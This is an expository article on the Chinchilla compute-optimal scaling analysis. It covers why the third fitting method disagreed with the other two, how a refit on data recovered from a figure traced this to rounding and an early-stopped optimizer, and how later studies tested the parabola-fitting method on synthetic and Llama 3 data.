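The frontier, the line of best model size against compute, flattened slightly on logarithmic axes as compute grew. In an appendix, the team fitted separate straight lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the frontier points, and these lines lead to different predictions. The team took the bend as a sign that the best models for large budgets might be even smaller than its main estimates.

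The Huber loss gives less weight to runs with large errors, and the formula had larger errors on runs at or below 10²¹ FLOPs than on higher-compute runs. By the team's account, the fit therefore followed the higher-compute runs, where the frontier was flatter, and extrapolated their lower slope to Gopher's compute budget. As a hypothetical example, if the slope were 0.54 in the lower half of the compute range and 0.46 in the upper half, a line through all the points would have a slope of about 0.50, while a line that mostly ignored the lower half would have a slope near 0.46.

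This was a reasonable explanation in 2022. The bend appeared in the frontier from the training curves, which Approach 1 finds without a loss formula or a numerical search, so the evidence for it did not depend on the third fit. The bend also shifted the estimate in the right direction. It could explain part of the older, larger disagreement with Kaplan as well as the disagreement among the three methods. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the Chinchilla models had more than 500 million. If the slope falls as models grow, a study of small models should find a higher exponent, as Kaplan's did.

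There were still two reasons to question this explanation. First, eight of the nine budgets in Approach 2 are at or below 10²¹ FLOPs, so the explanation treats runs from nearly all of those budgets as outliers. A robust penalty is meant to protect a fit from a few odd runs. If it discounts runs across most of the range, it is more natural to suspect that the formula or the fit is wrong. Second, discounting data should make an estimate less certain. If Approach 3 relied mainly on the high-compute runs, its interval should have been wider than one based on all the runs, but it was only 0.001 wide.

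The team could have tested the idea with its existing data by fitting Approach 3 to the highest-compute runs alone, or by comparing the slope of the top third of the frontier with 0.46. The appendix plots the three lines without giving their slopes, and the paper leaves the curvature to future work. Outsiders could not easily run either test, because the paper showed the losses only as colored points in a figure.

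The third method's estimate was low because its search for the best fit stopped early. The Chinchilla team instead attributed it to a bend in the frontier. If that were right, the method that follows the highest-compute runs should be the best guide to still larger budgets, and Chinchilla should have had closer to 40 billion parameters than 70 billion. The team partly accepted this, writing in its discussion that it might still be overestimating the best size for large models. A bend in the frontier is a separate problem, and it would affect all three methods, since each extrapolates along a power law.

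### Why Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters

From the three estimates, the team concluded that the best model for Gopher's budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The lower end comes entirely from Approach 3. The upper end is slightly above the other two methods' estimates and exactly a quarter of Gopher's size.

The team chose the larger end "due to both dataset and computational efficiency considerations", and did not elaborate. The dataset consideration is clear enough from the table describing the training text. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens already required 1.24 passes through the main collection of web pages and 3.4 through Wikipedia, which together supplied 46% of the mixture. The 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, which with the same mixture means more than two passes through the web pages and nearly six through Wikipedia. The books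 and a second web collection would also have started to repeat, bringing the share of repeated sources to 86%. All the runs behind the scaling estimates had used less than one pass through their data, so the smaller model would have taken the team further outside the conditions it had measured.

The choice of Chinchilla's size was sensible, but it obscured the disagreement among the methods. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that agrees with Approaches 1 and 2 and became the rule of thumb. All three methods predicted that Chinchilla would outperform Gopher, so that result could not show which method was right. To distinguish between them, the team would have needed to train a 40-billion-parameter model with the same compute. It had only two comparable runs at that scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and attributed this to the cost of training.

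### Readers who noticed the mismatch

In reading notes dated 14 February 2023, the machine-learning researcher Schaeffer (2023) asked why the third method differed from the other two and remarked that the confidence intervals were very narrow. He also found it odd that the paper first presents the fit as good and then attributes its failings to outliers, and he wondered whether the plotted data points were available. He repeated the Huber explanation without accepting or refuting it. Besiroglu and colleagues pursued much the same questions in their refit more than a year later.

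Another early critic had almost the opposite complaint. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), Zhang pointed out in 2023 how wide Chinchilla's confidence intervals were and questioned whether such uncertain estimates could guide anyone in practice. The same table supports both complaints, since one interval for *a* is 0.072 wide and another is 0.001 wide. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the 2022 result as two approaches that agreed and a third that did not.

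That description was available from the day the paper appeared, but few readers seem to have used it. One likely reason is that the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two outputs, and most readers needed just one. Developers used the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from Approaches 1 and 2, while researchers who wanted an equation used the fitted surface from Approach 3. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that researchers used the surface's published values in theories of why scaling laws exist and in calculations of how to divide compute between training a model and running it. Epoch's researchers had also relied on those values in earlier work.

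## Refitting the third method from recovered data

DeepMind published the losses behind Approach 3 only as colored dots in a chart. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues converted the dots back into numbers, fitted the same formula with the same penalty, and got different parameter values.

### Reading the losses off a figure

Each dot in the chart is one training run, with compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis, and final loss shown by color. The chart is a vector graphic, so the file stores each dot's coordinates and color code. The team converted the paper's PDF to SVG and wrote a program that listed the position and color of all 245 dots.

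Turning coordinates into values requires a scale for each axis. The vertical axis has labels but no tick marks, so the team assumed that each label is vertically centered on its value. The chart does not show the number of tokens, but it can be calculated from compute and model size using C ≈ 6ND. If the recovered model size is 5% too high, the token count will be about 5% too low.

The losses are less precise than the positions. The chart's color bar covers losses from 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale, in 256 shades. Each shade therefore spans about 0.36% of the loss (a factor of (5/2)^(1/256)), or 0.009 at a loss of 2.5. The team estimated the precision at about 0.01. This error is large compared with the loss differences that determine the best model size, but rounding raises losses about as often as it lowers them, so much of the error cancels over a few hundred runs.

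The 245 dots represent only some of the "over 400" runs that the Chinchilla paper mentions. The team left out five runs with unusually high losses, but this exclusion did not affect its verdict on the published fit. It then fitted the remaining 240 with the same Huber threshold and 4,500 starting points as DeepMind.

### The two fits side by side

| | Published fit (2022) | Refit (2024) | Standard error of the refit |
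|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| *a* | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Besiroglu and colleagues list 0.454 for the published fit. This matches the lower end of DeepMind's interval, but the α and β in the same column give 0.4565.

B changes the most, by a factor of five, but it is also the least certain of the five numbers, and a higher β offsets most of the increase. It is easier to compare what the two formulas predict. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the model-size term A/N^α is 0.360 in the published fit and 0.357 in the refit, which is practically the same. The fits differ in the other two terms, E and B/D^β, which together give the loss of an imaginary model with unlimited parameters:

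| Training tokens | E + B/D^β, published fit | E + B/D^β, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 |
| 1 trillion | 1.850 | 1.902 |

At 10 billion tokens, the two fits give the same loss to within 0.001. At a trillion tokens, more than DeepMind used in any run, they differ by 0.05. In the refit, the loss approaches a higher minimum, and does so faster, so the benefit of more text diminishes sooner. For the same compute, the optimal model under the refit is therefore larger and trained on less text.

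### Could chance explain the difference?

Refitting on a different set of runs always changes the estimates slightly, so Besiroglu and colleagues used two tests to check whether the change they found was larger than that.

The first is a chi-squared test on the parameters. For a single parameter, it divides the difference between the two estimates by the standard error and squares the result. Tested one at a time, E and β differ significantly, by about 4.7 and 3.9 standard errors, with p-values of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work.) The changes in A, B and α are not significant on their own.

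Testing all five together has to allow for the way their errors move together. Suppose two estimates have errors with a correlation of 0.99, so that when one is too high, the other nearly always is too. If both differ from the published values by one standard error in the same direction, nothing unusual has happened, and the joint statistic is 1.0. If they differ by one standard error in opposite directions, the statistic is 200. The general formula is

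χ² = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d,

where d is the list of differences in log A, log B, log E, α and β, and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. The team estimated Σ from 4,000 bootstrap refits. If chance were the only cause, χ² would average 5, one for each parameter. The reported p-value is below 10⁻⁴⁸, which requires a χ² of at least about 235.

The exact exponent of such a small p-value means little, because it depends on the normal approximation holding far into the tail, where no one can check it. But the test is conservative if the 240 runs are a random subset of the 400, because the two fits then share data and should differ by less than Σ implies.

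The second test compares how well each formula describes the 240 losses. It turns the Huber penalty into a probability distribution for the errors, with density proportional to exp(−Huber(r/σ)), where r is the error in log loss and σ is an adjustable width. Each fit has a *log likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability density of the observed losses under that fit, and a higher value means the formula describes the losses better.

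| Parameters | Log likelihood | Average error this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Published fit, rounded as printed | 562 | 1.8% |
| Published fit, unrounded | 838 | 0.56% |
| Refit | 880 | 0.47% |

The percentages in the last column come from the log likelihoods. With a Huber threshold as small as 0.001, the errors follow almost exactly a Laplace distribution, whose maximum log likelihood for 240 runs is −240 × (1 + log 2m), where m is the mean absolute error in log loss. Solving for m gives the percentages.

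A *likelihood-ratio test* doubles the gap between two log likelihoods and compares the result with the chi-squared distribution. The refit adjusts five parameters that the published fit holds fixed, and this freedom alone would produce a doubled gap of about 5 on average. The doubled gap between the refit and the unrounded published values is 84, with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The refit paper also contains two errors. A table in its appendix gives the log likelihood of the rounded published fit as 635.04, while the main text gives 562.25. The table's figure is exactly twice the gap between 879.77 and 562.25, so it is the test statistic printed in the wrong column. The p-value beside it, 5 × 10⁻¹³⁵, is correct for that statistic, but the main text wrongly gives it as below 10⁻²³⁵. Neither error affects the conclusion.

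### The rounded exponent

Two separate faults contributed to the poor fit. The printed formula's log likelihood is 318 points below the refit's, and replacing the printed values with the unrounded ones removes 276 of those points. Rounding therefore accounts for 87% of the apparent misfit, and the other fault for the rest.

The damage comes mainly from β, which the Chinchilla paper prints as 0.28 although the value in its source files is 0.2849. A difference of 0.0049 looks negligible, but it is the exponent of a very large number. At 100 billion tokens, it multiplies B/D^β by

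(10¹¹)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13,

so the data term comes out 13% too high. This adds about 0.04 to a loss of around 2. The error has the same sign for every run, which is why the printed formula predicted losses that were too high almost everywhere.

The rounding affected readers who copied the printed formula. At Gopher's budget, the printed exponents give an optimum of 32 billion parameters and 93 tokens per parameter, while the unrounded ones give 40 billion and 59. DeepMind's own projections were not affected, since the paper's figure for that budget is also 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues list several later works that relied on the published fit. One group used it to choose the size and training time of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model, and another used it to weigh the carbon footprint of training against the loss. A popular essay used it to argue that developers might run out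 of text.

Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because the unrounded fit is still significantly worse than the refit. The remaining gap of 42 points corresponds to an average error of 0.56% for the unrounded fit and 0.47% for the refit, and the two fits look much alike in a plot of the errors. Yet this small gap accounts for the whole difference between 40 billion parameters and the other two methods' answer.

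### The search that stopped early

The Chinchilla paper defines the objective as a sum of Huber penalties over the runs, but the code the team ran averaged them. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this after the first version of the refit appeared.

The sum and the average have the same best fit, because dividing a function by a constant does not move its minimum. The change still matters in practice because L-BFGS stops at fixed thresholds, which do not shrink along with the function.

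Take a run whose loss the formula misses by 1%, so that r = 0.01. Its Huber penalty is

0.001 × (0.01 − 0.0005) = 0.0000095.

If all 400 runs had errors of this size, the sum would be 0.0038, but the average would be only 0.0000095. In SciPy, a widely used Python library, the default settings end an L-BFGS search when a step lowers a function this small by less than about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹. That threshold is strict for the sum, at less than a millionth of its value, but it is about 1/4,300 of the average. A search moving along a flat valley can easily improve the average by less than that in one step while still far from the minimum.

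SciPy also stops when the slope falls below 10⁻⁵, and averaging makes this condition easier to meet too. Each run's penalty rises by at most 0.001 per unit of error, so raising all the predictions together changes the average at a rate of at most 0.001, only 100 times the threshold. Near the best fit, the runs that the formula overestimates offset those that it underestimates. Once the sizes of the two groups differ by less than about 1% of the runs, the slope in that direction is already below the threshold. For the sum over 400 runs, the slope can reach 0.4, or 40,000 times the threshold.

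The penalty is so flat around its minimum that a search can stop far from the best values with a penalty that is nearly as low. The large grid of starting points didn't prevent this, because all 4,500 searches used the same stopping thresholds.

The formula printed in the Chinchilla paper is correct, so readers could not have found this fault without the code or the data. Both are often missing in this field. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 came with analysis code. The Chinchilla team could have caught the fault easily by multiplying the function by 1,000 and fitting again, since the answer would have stayed the same if the search had reached the lowest point.

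The practice also continued after the correction. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) describe the standard procedure as minimizing the average penalty, and they run it with SciPy's default settings, which they call common practice. They built a slower search that can prove what the lowest possible penalty is, and compared the standard procedure against it on four sets of training runs, one of which Epoch recovered from another Chinchilla figure. With a grid close to DeepMind's, the standard fits had penalties 2% to 180% above the minimum, though all were within 10⁻⁵ of it in absolute terms.

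Mlodozeniec and Frei did not measure how much of the excess came from averaging and how much from the choice of starting points, but they did show why such small amounts matter. For each set of runs, they looked for other formulas that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's, and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest training compute. The formulas' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

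### Why the intervals were so narrow

The same fault explains the interval of 0.454 to 0.455. A bootstrap works only if each refit reaches the best fit for its own sample. According to Borgeaud, the searches stopped so early that the parameters barely moved from their starting values. If the refits all started from the same values, they would return nearly the same answer whichever runs were in the sample, and the spread would mostly reflect the stopping rule.

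The refit estimates that the best value of *a* varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.018. If each search started from the same point and covered only 2% of the distance to its own best value, the reported values would have a standard deviation of 0.02 × 0.018 = 0.00036, close to the 0.0004 that the published interval implies. Real searches do not all stop at the same fraction of the way, but the example shows how a bootstrap can make a moderate uncertainty look tiny without any visible sign of failure.

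Besiroglu and colleagues had suspected the interval before they knew the cause, using an argument that needs no access to the code. For a standard error of 0.018, an 80% interval is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 ≈ 0.046 wide, which they rounded to 0.05. The published interval is 0.001 wide, or 50 times narrower. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, and

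240 × 2,500 = 600,000.

The paper prints this multiplication as 240 × 2116 = 600,000, but the product is about 508,000. The 2,116 is 46², calculated from the unrounded width, while the 600,000 comes from the rounded width. The published interval is rounded to three decimals, so its true width could have been almost 0.002. Even at that width, the argument gives about 128,000 runs, roughly 300 times as many as DeepMind had.

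One innocent explanation was still possible. The DeepMind team might have fitted the formula to many intermediate losses from each run, although its paper says that it used only final losses. This would have given it hundreds of thousands of data points, but losses from the same run resemble each other and so add little information. For N points in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the number of independent points they are worth is

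N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If each of 500 runs supplied 1,000 losses, and losses from the same run had a correlation of 0.5, the 500,000 points would carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, which is still far too few.

### What the corrected fit recommends

At Gopher's budget, the refitted formula puts the optimum at about 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues summarize the optimal ratio as around 20 tokens per parameter under the refit and around 70 under the published fit. The published fit's ratio depends on the budget, and it reaches 70 only at about seven times Gopher's.

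The corrected exponent is 0.513, slightly above 0.5, whereas the published one was below 0.5. In the refit, the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore falls by about 6% for every tenfold increase in compute. Given its standard error, the exponent is also compatible with a constant ratio.

The uncertainty grows with extrapolation. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the refit's range runs from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, with a central estimate of about 16. This corresponds to models with 0.65 to 2 trillion parameters. The range excludes the published fit's estimate of more than 90 tokens per parameter, but it includes 10 and 30 as well as the rule of 20. Correcting the third method removed its contradiction with the other two, which the team emphasized, but also showed that the method had been imprecise from the start.

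### From the first version to the second

Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper in April 2024 and the second on 16 May. In the first, they reported the bad fit, the narrow intervals and the contradiction with the other two approaches, but could not explain them. By the second, they had found the unrounded values and had Borgeaud's explanation.

The new information changed the relative importance of the three complaints. The bad fit had been the most striking, because a plot of the errors showed that the printed formula missed nearly every run in the same direction. Most of that error came from rounding in the reported result, while the narrow intervals and the contradictory recommendation came from the fit itself. The second version gave a cause for both of these, which the people who ran the original program had confirmed, and warned readers not to dismiss early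 stopping as minor just because the plots now looked similar.

The estimates changed little between the first version and the second. A fell from 514.0 to 482.01 and B from 2,115.2 to 2,085.43, both by a small fraction of their standard errors.

### A check on the recovered data

These results depend on the team having read the figure correctly. An April 2024 post on the blog Shape of Code, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, checked this by extracting the dots again, directly from the PDF without converting it to SVG. The compute values agreed with the team's to five decimal places, but the model sizes appeared to differ by about 10%.

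The difference came from the vertical axis, which has no tick marks. The team had taken the position of each text label and added an estimate of half the height of a character. The blog post instead used a dashed line labeled "40B" in the chart and assumed that it marks exactly 40 billion parameters. When the author wrote to the team, Besiroglu replied that the line was more likely at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, based on the published values for Gopher's budget. The neighboring chart, which has model size on its horizontal axis, confirmed this by showing the line at 39.554 billion. According to the post, a shift this small is enough to produce the 10% difference.

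The post nevertheless goes on to present a corrected set of axis positions and a corrected fit, and these do not match what the exchange had established. In the team's original code, each factor of ten in model size covers 97.418 units of height, and the "40B" line is 39.241 units below the mark for 100 billion. This puts the line at

100 billion / 10^(39.241/97.418) = 39.55 billion,

the very value that the blog found in the neighboring chart. The blog's corrected positions stretch each factor of ten to 98.61 units, which puts the line back at exactly 40 billion. By the post's own evidence, the team's scale was right and needed no correction.

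The blog's fit is still useful for testing how much such an error would matter. Under that fit, a model that the team reads as having 100 million parameters has about 109 million, while the counts for the largest models hardly change.

| | Refit (standard error) | Fit with the blog's scale (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.80 (0.03) |
| A | 482 (125) | 370 (148) |
| B | 2,085 (1,293) | 2,399 (1,152) |
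| α | 0.35 (0.02) | 0.33 (0.02) |
| β | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.37 (0.02) |

No parameter changes by more than about one standard error, and *a* rises only from 0.51 to 0.53. Like the printed β of 0.28, the blog's exponents are given to only two decimals, which is too coarse for calculating a reliable ratio of tokens to parameters.

The result also holds under larger changes to the model sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures. They ran the refit's code with the listed sizes, the sizes from the standard formula, and the sizes from a modified formula that reproduces most of the listed ones. In all three cases, the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter and fell by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for every tenfold increase in compute.

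## Testing the second method and the remaining fitting choices

The refit made Approach 3 agree with Approaches 1 and 2, which is reassuring only if those two were sound. Approach 2 is especially worth checking because it is probably the most widely used of the three. Czech and colleagues list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the organizations that have relied on it. It fits only a few parabolas and a straight line, so it has no search that could stop too early. But the curve of loss against model size is not exactly a parabola, so the method produces errors even when the data are perfect.

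### A parabola fitted to perfect data

Czech and colleagues tested Approach 2 on synthetic data for which they knew the right answer. They calculated the losses of imaginary training runs from a loss formula with fixed parameter values. They added no noise, so any error comes from the method. The runs covered five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs, each with 15 model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale around the true optimum.

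When the exponents were equal, α = β = 0.31, Approach 2 gave the right answer to within the computer's rounding error. The team then used the exponents printed in the Chinchilla paper, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with model sizes from one-sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. The method still found the correct value of *b*, 0.548, but it recommended too few tokens at every budget. The 4.1% error given in the paper is in the logarithm of the constant in front of the power law, and the error in tokens is 5.1%. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the method recommends 3.83 trillion tokens instead of the correct 4.04 trillion, according to an earlier web article by Czech and colleagues.

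### Why the lowest point moves

The cause is the shape of the IsoFLOP curve. Let x be the natural logarithm of model size divided by the optimal size, so that x = 0 at the optimum. At fixed compute, a larger model gets proportionally less text, and the loss becomes

L = E + P × e^(−αx) + Q × e^(βx),

where P and Q are the values of A/N^α and B/D^β at the optimum. The best division of compute satisfies αP = βQ. Calling this common value m, the derivatives at x = 0 are

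- L′ = −αP + βQ = 0,
- L″ = α²P + β²Q = m(α + β),
- L‴ = −α³P + β³Q = m(β² − α²).

The third derivative measures how lopsided the curve is, and it is zero only if α = β. If α is larger than β, the loss rises more slowly towards larger models. A parabola is symmetric, so the best-fitting one shifts towards the shallower side, and its lowest point gives a model that is too large and too few tokens.

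The size of the shift follows from the same derivatives. For 15 evenly spaced sizes that extend a distance h on either side of the optimum, a least-squares parabola has its lowest point at about

x = 0.114 × (α − β) × h².

With sizes up to 16 times the optimum, h is ln 16 ≈ 2.77, and the printed exponents give x ≈ 0.053. This approximation reproduces the errors in the team's simulations:

| Model sizes tested, relative to the optimum | Shortfall in tokens from the formula | Shortfall in the simulation |
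|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 | 0.3% | 0.33% |
| 1/4 to 4 | 1.3% | 1.30% |
| 1/8 to 8 | 2.9% | 2.90% |
| 1/16 to 16 | 5.1% | 5.10% |

Because m cancels out, the shift does not depend on the compute budget, so every estimated model size is too large by the same percentage. This raises the intercept of the line of log N against log C but leaves its slope, the exponent *a*, unchanged.

This bias is minor for Chinchilla. The simulation used exponents from the faulty 2022 fit, which made the curve look more lopsided than it probably is. With the refit's exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, the same formula gives a model 1.6% too small for the widest range of sizes. By comparison, the chance error in Approach 2's published exponent means the optimal model size at Gopher's budget could be anywhere from 50 to 91 billion parameters. The bias matters more when the exponents are far apart. On a test surface with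 α three times as large as β, the shortfall in tokens reached 23%.

### Budgets that miss the center

These simulations placed the model sizes symmetrically around the true optimum, but a real team has to choose the sizes without knowing the optimum. To test the effect of a wrong guess, Czech and colleagues returned to the surface with equal exponents and centered every range at three times the optimal number of tokens. With ranges from one-eighth to eight times the center, the estimate at 10²⁴ FLOPs was 419 billion tokens instead of 408 billion, or 2.6% too high.

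Narrow ranges do worse when the center is badly placed. If the center is three times the optimal number of tokens, a range from half to twice the center covers 1.5 to 6 times the optimum and misses the lowest point of the curve. A wider range reduces this error but increases the error from a lopsided curve, so no single width protects against both.

If the center is off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again unaffected. In another simulation, the miss grew with compute: the center was correct at the smallest budget and drifted to three times the optimum at the largest. This tilted the fitted line, so both the exponent and the intercept were wrong. With ranges from one-eighth to eight times the center, the tilt is only about 0.003, a tenth of the standard error of Approach 2 in the Chinchilla paper. But the error it causes grows as the line is extrapolated, whereas the error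 from a constant miss stays at the same percentage.

Drift is easy to produce by accident. If a team centers its ranges using an old estimate of *a* = 0.73 when the true value is 0.50, each tenfold increase in compute moves the center another factor of 10^0.23, or 1.7, away from the optimum. Czech and colleagues point to published IsoFLOP curves from the Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek studies in which the ranges are visibly off-center, by amounts that vary with the compute budget. They do not estimate how much error this caused in each study. Errors of different kinds can partly cancel or add up. On their most lopsided surface, drift and asymmetry together gave errors of up to 35%.

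### Llama 3 and the Chinchilla data

The largest practical case in the study is Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. Czech and colleagues recovered data for 133 smaller test runs from a figure in Meta's report, much as Epoch had done with Chinchilla. The runs cover ten compute budgets, the largest of them 10²² FLOPs. Approach 2 gave *b* = 0.5368 on these data, which matches Meta's published 0.537 and suggests the recovery was accurate.

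The team then fitted Approach 3 to the same runs and extrapolated both methods to the budget of the 405-billion-parameter model, which is 3,800 times the largest budget tested. Approach 2's estimate of the optimal number of tokens was about 60% higher than Approach 3's. Over such a long extrapolation, a difference of only 0.04 between the exponents would produce this gap if the two fitted lines crossed in the middle of the tested budgets.

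To express the gap as a cost, the team calculated how much compute would reach the same loss if it were divided optimally, and counted the rest as wasted. For Llama 3 the waste came to 6.5% of the budget, with a 90% bootstrap interval of about 2% to 14%. The derivatives above show how such a figure arises. An error of x in log model size raises the loss by about L″x²/2, or m(α + β)x²/2, while 1% more compute lowers the optimal loss by about 0.01 × m. The wasted share is therefore roughly

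(α + β) × x²/2.

When the token count is 60% too high, the absolute value of x is 0.47, and the refit's α + β of 0.71 gives a waste of about 8%, close to the team's figure for a different dataset. Because x is squared, small errors waste very little compute. A model that is 10% too large wastes about 0.3%. Even a waste of 6.5% would be hard to see in the final model, since that much compute at Llama 3's scale changes the loss by about 0.001 on the refitted Chinchilla surface.

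The two biases the team had isolated explain little of the Llama 3 gap. When the team simulated Llama 3's loss surface with a threefold drift, only 0.2% of the budget was wasted, which corresponds to an error of about 8% in model size. The rest of the gap must come from where the runs were actually placed, noise in their losses, or Approach 3.

Czech and colleagues made the same comparison on the recovered Chinchilla data, fitting both methods again without first removing any points. At a budget of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, they found a waste of 37.9%, which implies that the two fits disagree by roughly a factor of three in model size. The published estimates are much closer. Approach 2 gave 63 billion parameters in 2022 and the refit gives 72 billion, a difference that would waste less than 1%. The larger gap may arise because fits of Approach 3 to unfiltered Chinchilla data can favor much larger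 models than the refit does. Because the 37.9% compares two new estimates, it is weak evidence of how wrong the published Approach 2 estimate was.

### What filtering changes

Approach 2 can be defended on the ground that most of the damage comes from a few badly placed runs. Czech and colleagues tested this by cleaning the data in stages:

1. They removed duplicate model sizes and any budget with fewer than six sizes left.
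2. They removed runs that lay much farther from the parabola's minimum than the nearer end of the range did, along with isolated outliers.
3. They removed whole budgets whose losses did not form a clear U.
4. They checked again that each remaining budget had at least six sizes.

On the Llama 3 data, the two methods then gave almost the same answer. Nearly all the improvement came from the second and third stages, which target known weaknesses of Approach 2. On the Chinchilla data, the waste fell from 37.9% to 12.5%. An analyst who inspects the curves and discards the unsuitable ones can remove much of the disagreement while still fitting parabolas. The remaining 12.5% waste corresponds to model sizes that differ by a factor of about 1.8.

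Calling this difference "waste" assumes that Approach 3 is right. The team measured every loss on a surface of the form E + A/N^α + B/D^β and lists the correctness of that formula among the study's assumptions. The Llama 3 and Chinchilla comparisons require the formula to be true of real models, while the simulations only show what happens if it is. If the loss of real models followed a different formula, Approach 3 would extrapolate the wrong curve, and Approach 2, which assumes only a rough parabola near each minimum, might be closer to the truth. Agreement after filtering makes a large error in either method less likely on the Llama 3 data, but it cannot show that the formula holds at 3,800 times the tested compute.

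Approach 2 also uses its data less efficiently than Approach 3. In simulations with equal exponents and perfectly centered ranges, where Approach 2 has no bias, its estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of Approach 3's, so its standard error was almost three times as large for the same runs. A sound analysis should therefore produce a wide interval for Approach 2, like the one in the Chinchilla paper.

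### Changing the data and the objective in Approach 3

If Approach 3 is the standard for judging Approach 2, its answer should not depend much on reasonable choices in the analysis. The recovered Chinchilla data allow a check, because several fits now apply the same formula to overlapping sets of runs. The fits differ in which runs they include and in their *objective*, the measure of error they minimize.

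| Runs | Objective | *a* | Best size at Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240, without the five outliers | Huber, on log loss | 0.513 | 72 billion | 18 |
| 245, with the five outliers | Huber, on log loss | 0.567 (printed as 0.512) | 123 billion | 6 |
| 217, below 10²¹ FLOPs | Squared error, on loss | 0.567 | 124 billion | 6 |
| 217, below 10²¹ FLOPs | Squared error, on log loss | 0.557 | 112 billion | 8 |
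| 217, below 10²¹ FLOPs | Huber, from a public fitting library | 0.557 | 117 billion | 7 |

Besiroglu and colleagues made the first two fits, and Czech and colleagues made the other three. The last two columns come from applying the formulas for N_opt and D_opt to the fitted values. The values of *a* span only about 0.05, but at Gopher's budget the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters ranges from 6 to 18.

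The *a* of 0.512 printed for the fit with all 245 runs is a mistake. The same table gives α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, so *a* = β/(α + β) should be 0.567. The error is in *a* and not in β, because the appendix reports a p-value of 0.0024 for the difference between this β and the published one, and a β of 0.452 gives about that p-value. An *a* of 0.512 would require a β of about 0.36, which would not differ significantly from the published value. The printed number may have been carried over from the main fit, where *a* is 0.5126.

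The appendix also says that these estimates give an optimal ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter, consistent with the rule of 20. The printed values give that ratio only at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, near the bottom of the tested range, and a ratio of about 6 at Gopher's budget. The refit's conclusion about the 2022 values still holds when the five runs are put back, but the ratio of about 20 at large budgets depends on leaving them out.

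It is reasonable to leave out the five runs because each had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, a fiftieth of the Chinchilla ratio, and their losses were much higher than the formula could explain. With so little text, the data term B/D^β accounts for much of the loss, so fitting these runs makes that term steeper, which raises β and with it *a*. Including them also makes the estimates less certain. The standard error of *a* rises from 0.018 to 0.032, and that of B is about five times B itself. Given this uncertainty, 0.567 is compatible with 0.513. A formula meant for ordinary training runs need not describe such extreme ones, but five runs out of 245 should not change a well-determined answer this much.

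The three fits to 217 runs differ by only 0.01 in *a*, so the choice among their objectives matters little, and most of their difference from 0.513 probably comes from the selection of runs. This is not certain, because none of them uses exactly the refit's objective. Their values of β, between 0.41 and 0.46, are similar to those of the fit with the outliers restored, which suggests that the 217 runs include some or all of the five outliers. The three fits also exclude the runs with the most compute, so they have to extrapolate further to reach Gopher's budget.

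An incomplete search is an unlikely explanation. Czech and colleagues searched over only two of the five parameters, α and β, because once those are fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B. On their lopsided test surface, this reduced the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature from a very large value to about 11. An ordinary five-parameter search with the same objective gave the same results on the Chinchilla runs.

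The refit's bootstrap could not reveal this sensitivity because the team fixed the exclusions and the objective before drawing any samples. The standard error of 0.018 therefore understates how much *a* could reasonably vary. Schaeffer and colleagues found a ratio near 20 under three parameter counts, but they did not vary the exclusions or the objective, so their result does not resolve this uncertainty.

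The dependence on five runs also affects how to interpret the restored agreement. Besiroglu and colleagues cite the match with Approaches 1 and 2 as further evidence for their own parameter values, which is a fair reason to prefer 0.513 to 0.567. But anyone who uses those two approaches to choose between fits of Approach 3 cannot also count the chosen fit as fully independent support for them.

### Choices that papers leave out

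Readers can weigh such choices only if researchers report them. Li and colleagues' survey of 51 scaling papers found many gaps besides missing code and fitting methods. In 15 papers, the researchers did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute. Only 17 papers provided the measured scores or the trained models. Many did not give the number of data points in each fit, and most of those that did had fewer than 50. Most papers did not report any meaningful check of the fitted law, such as a prediction for a larger model.

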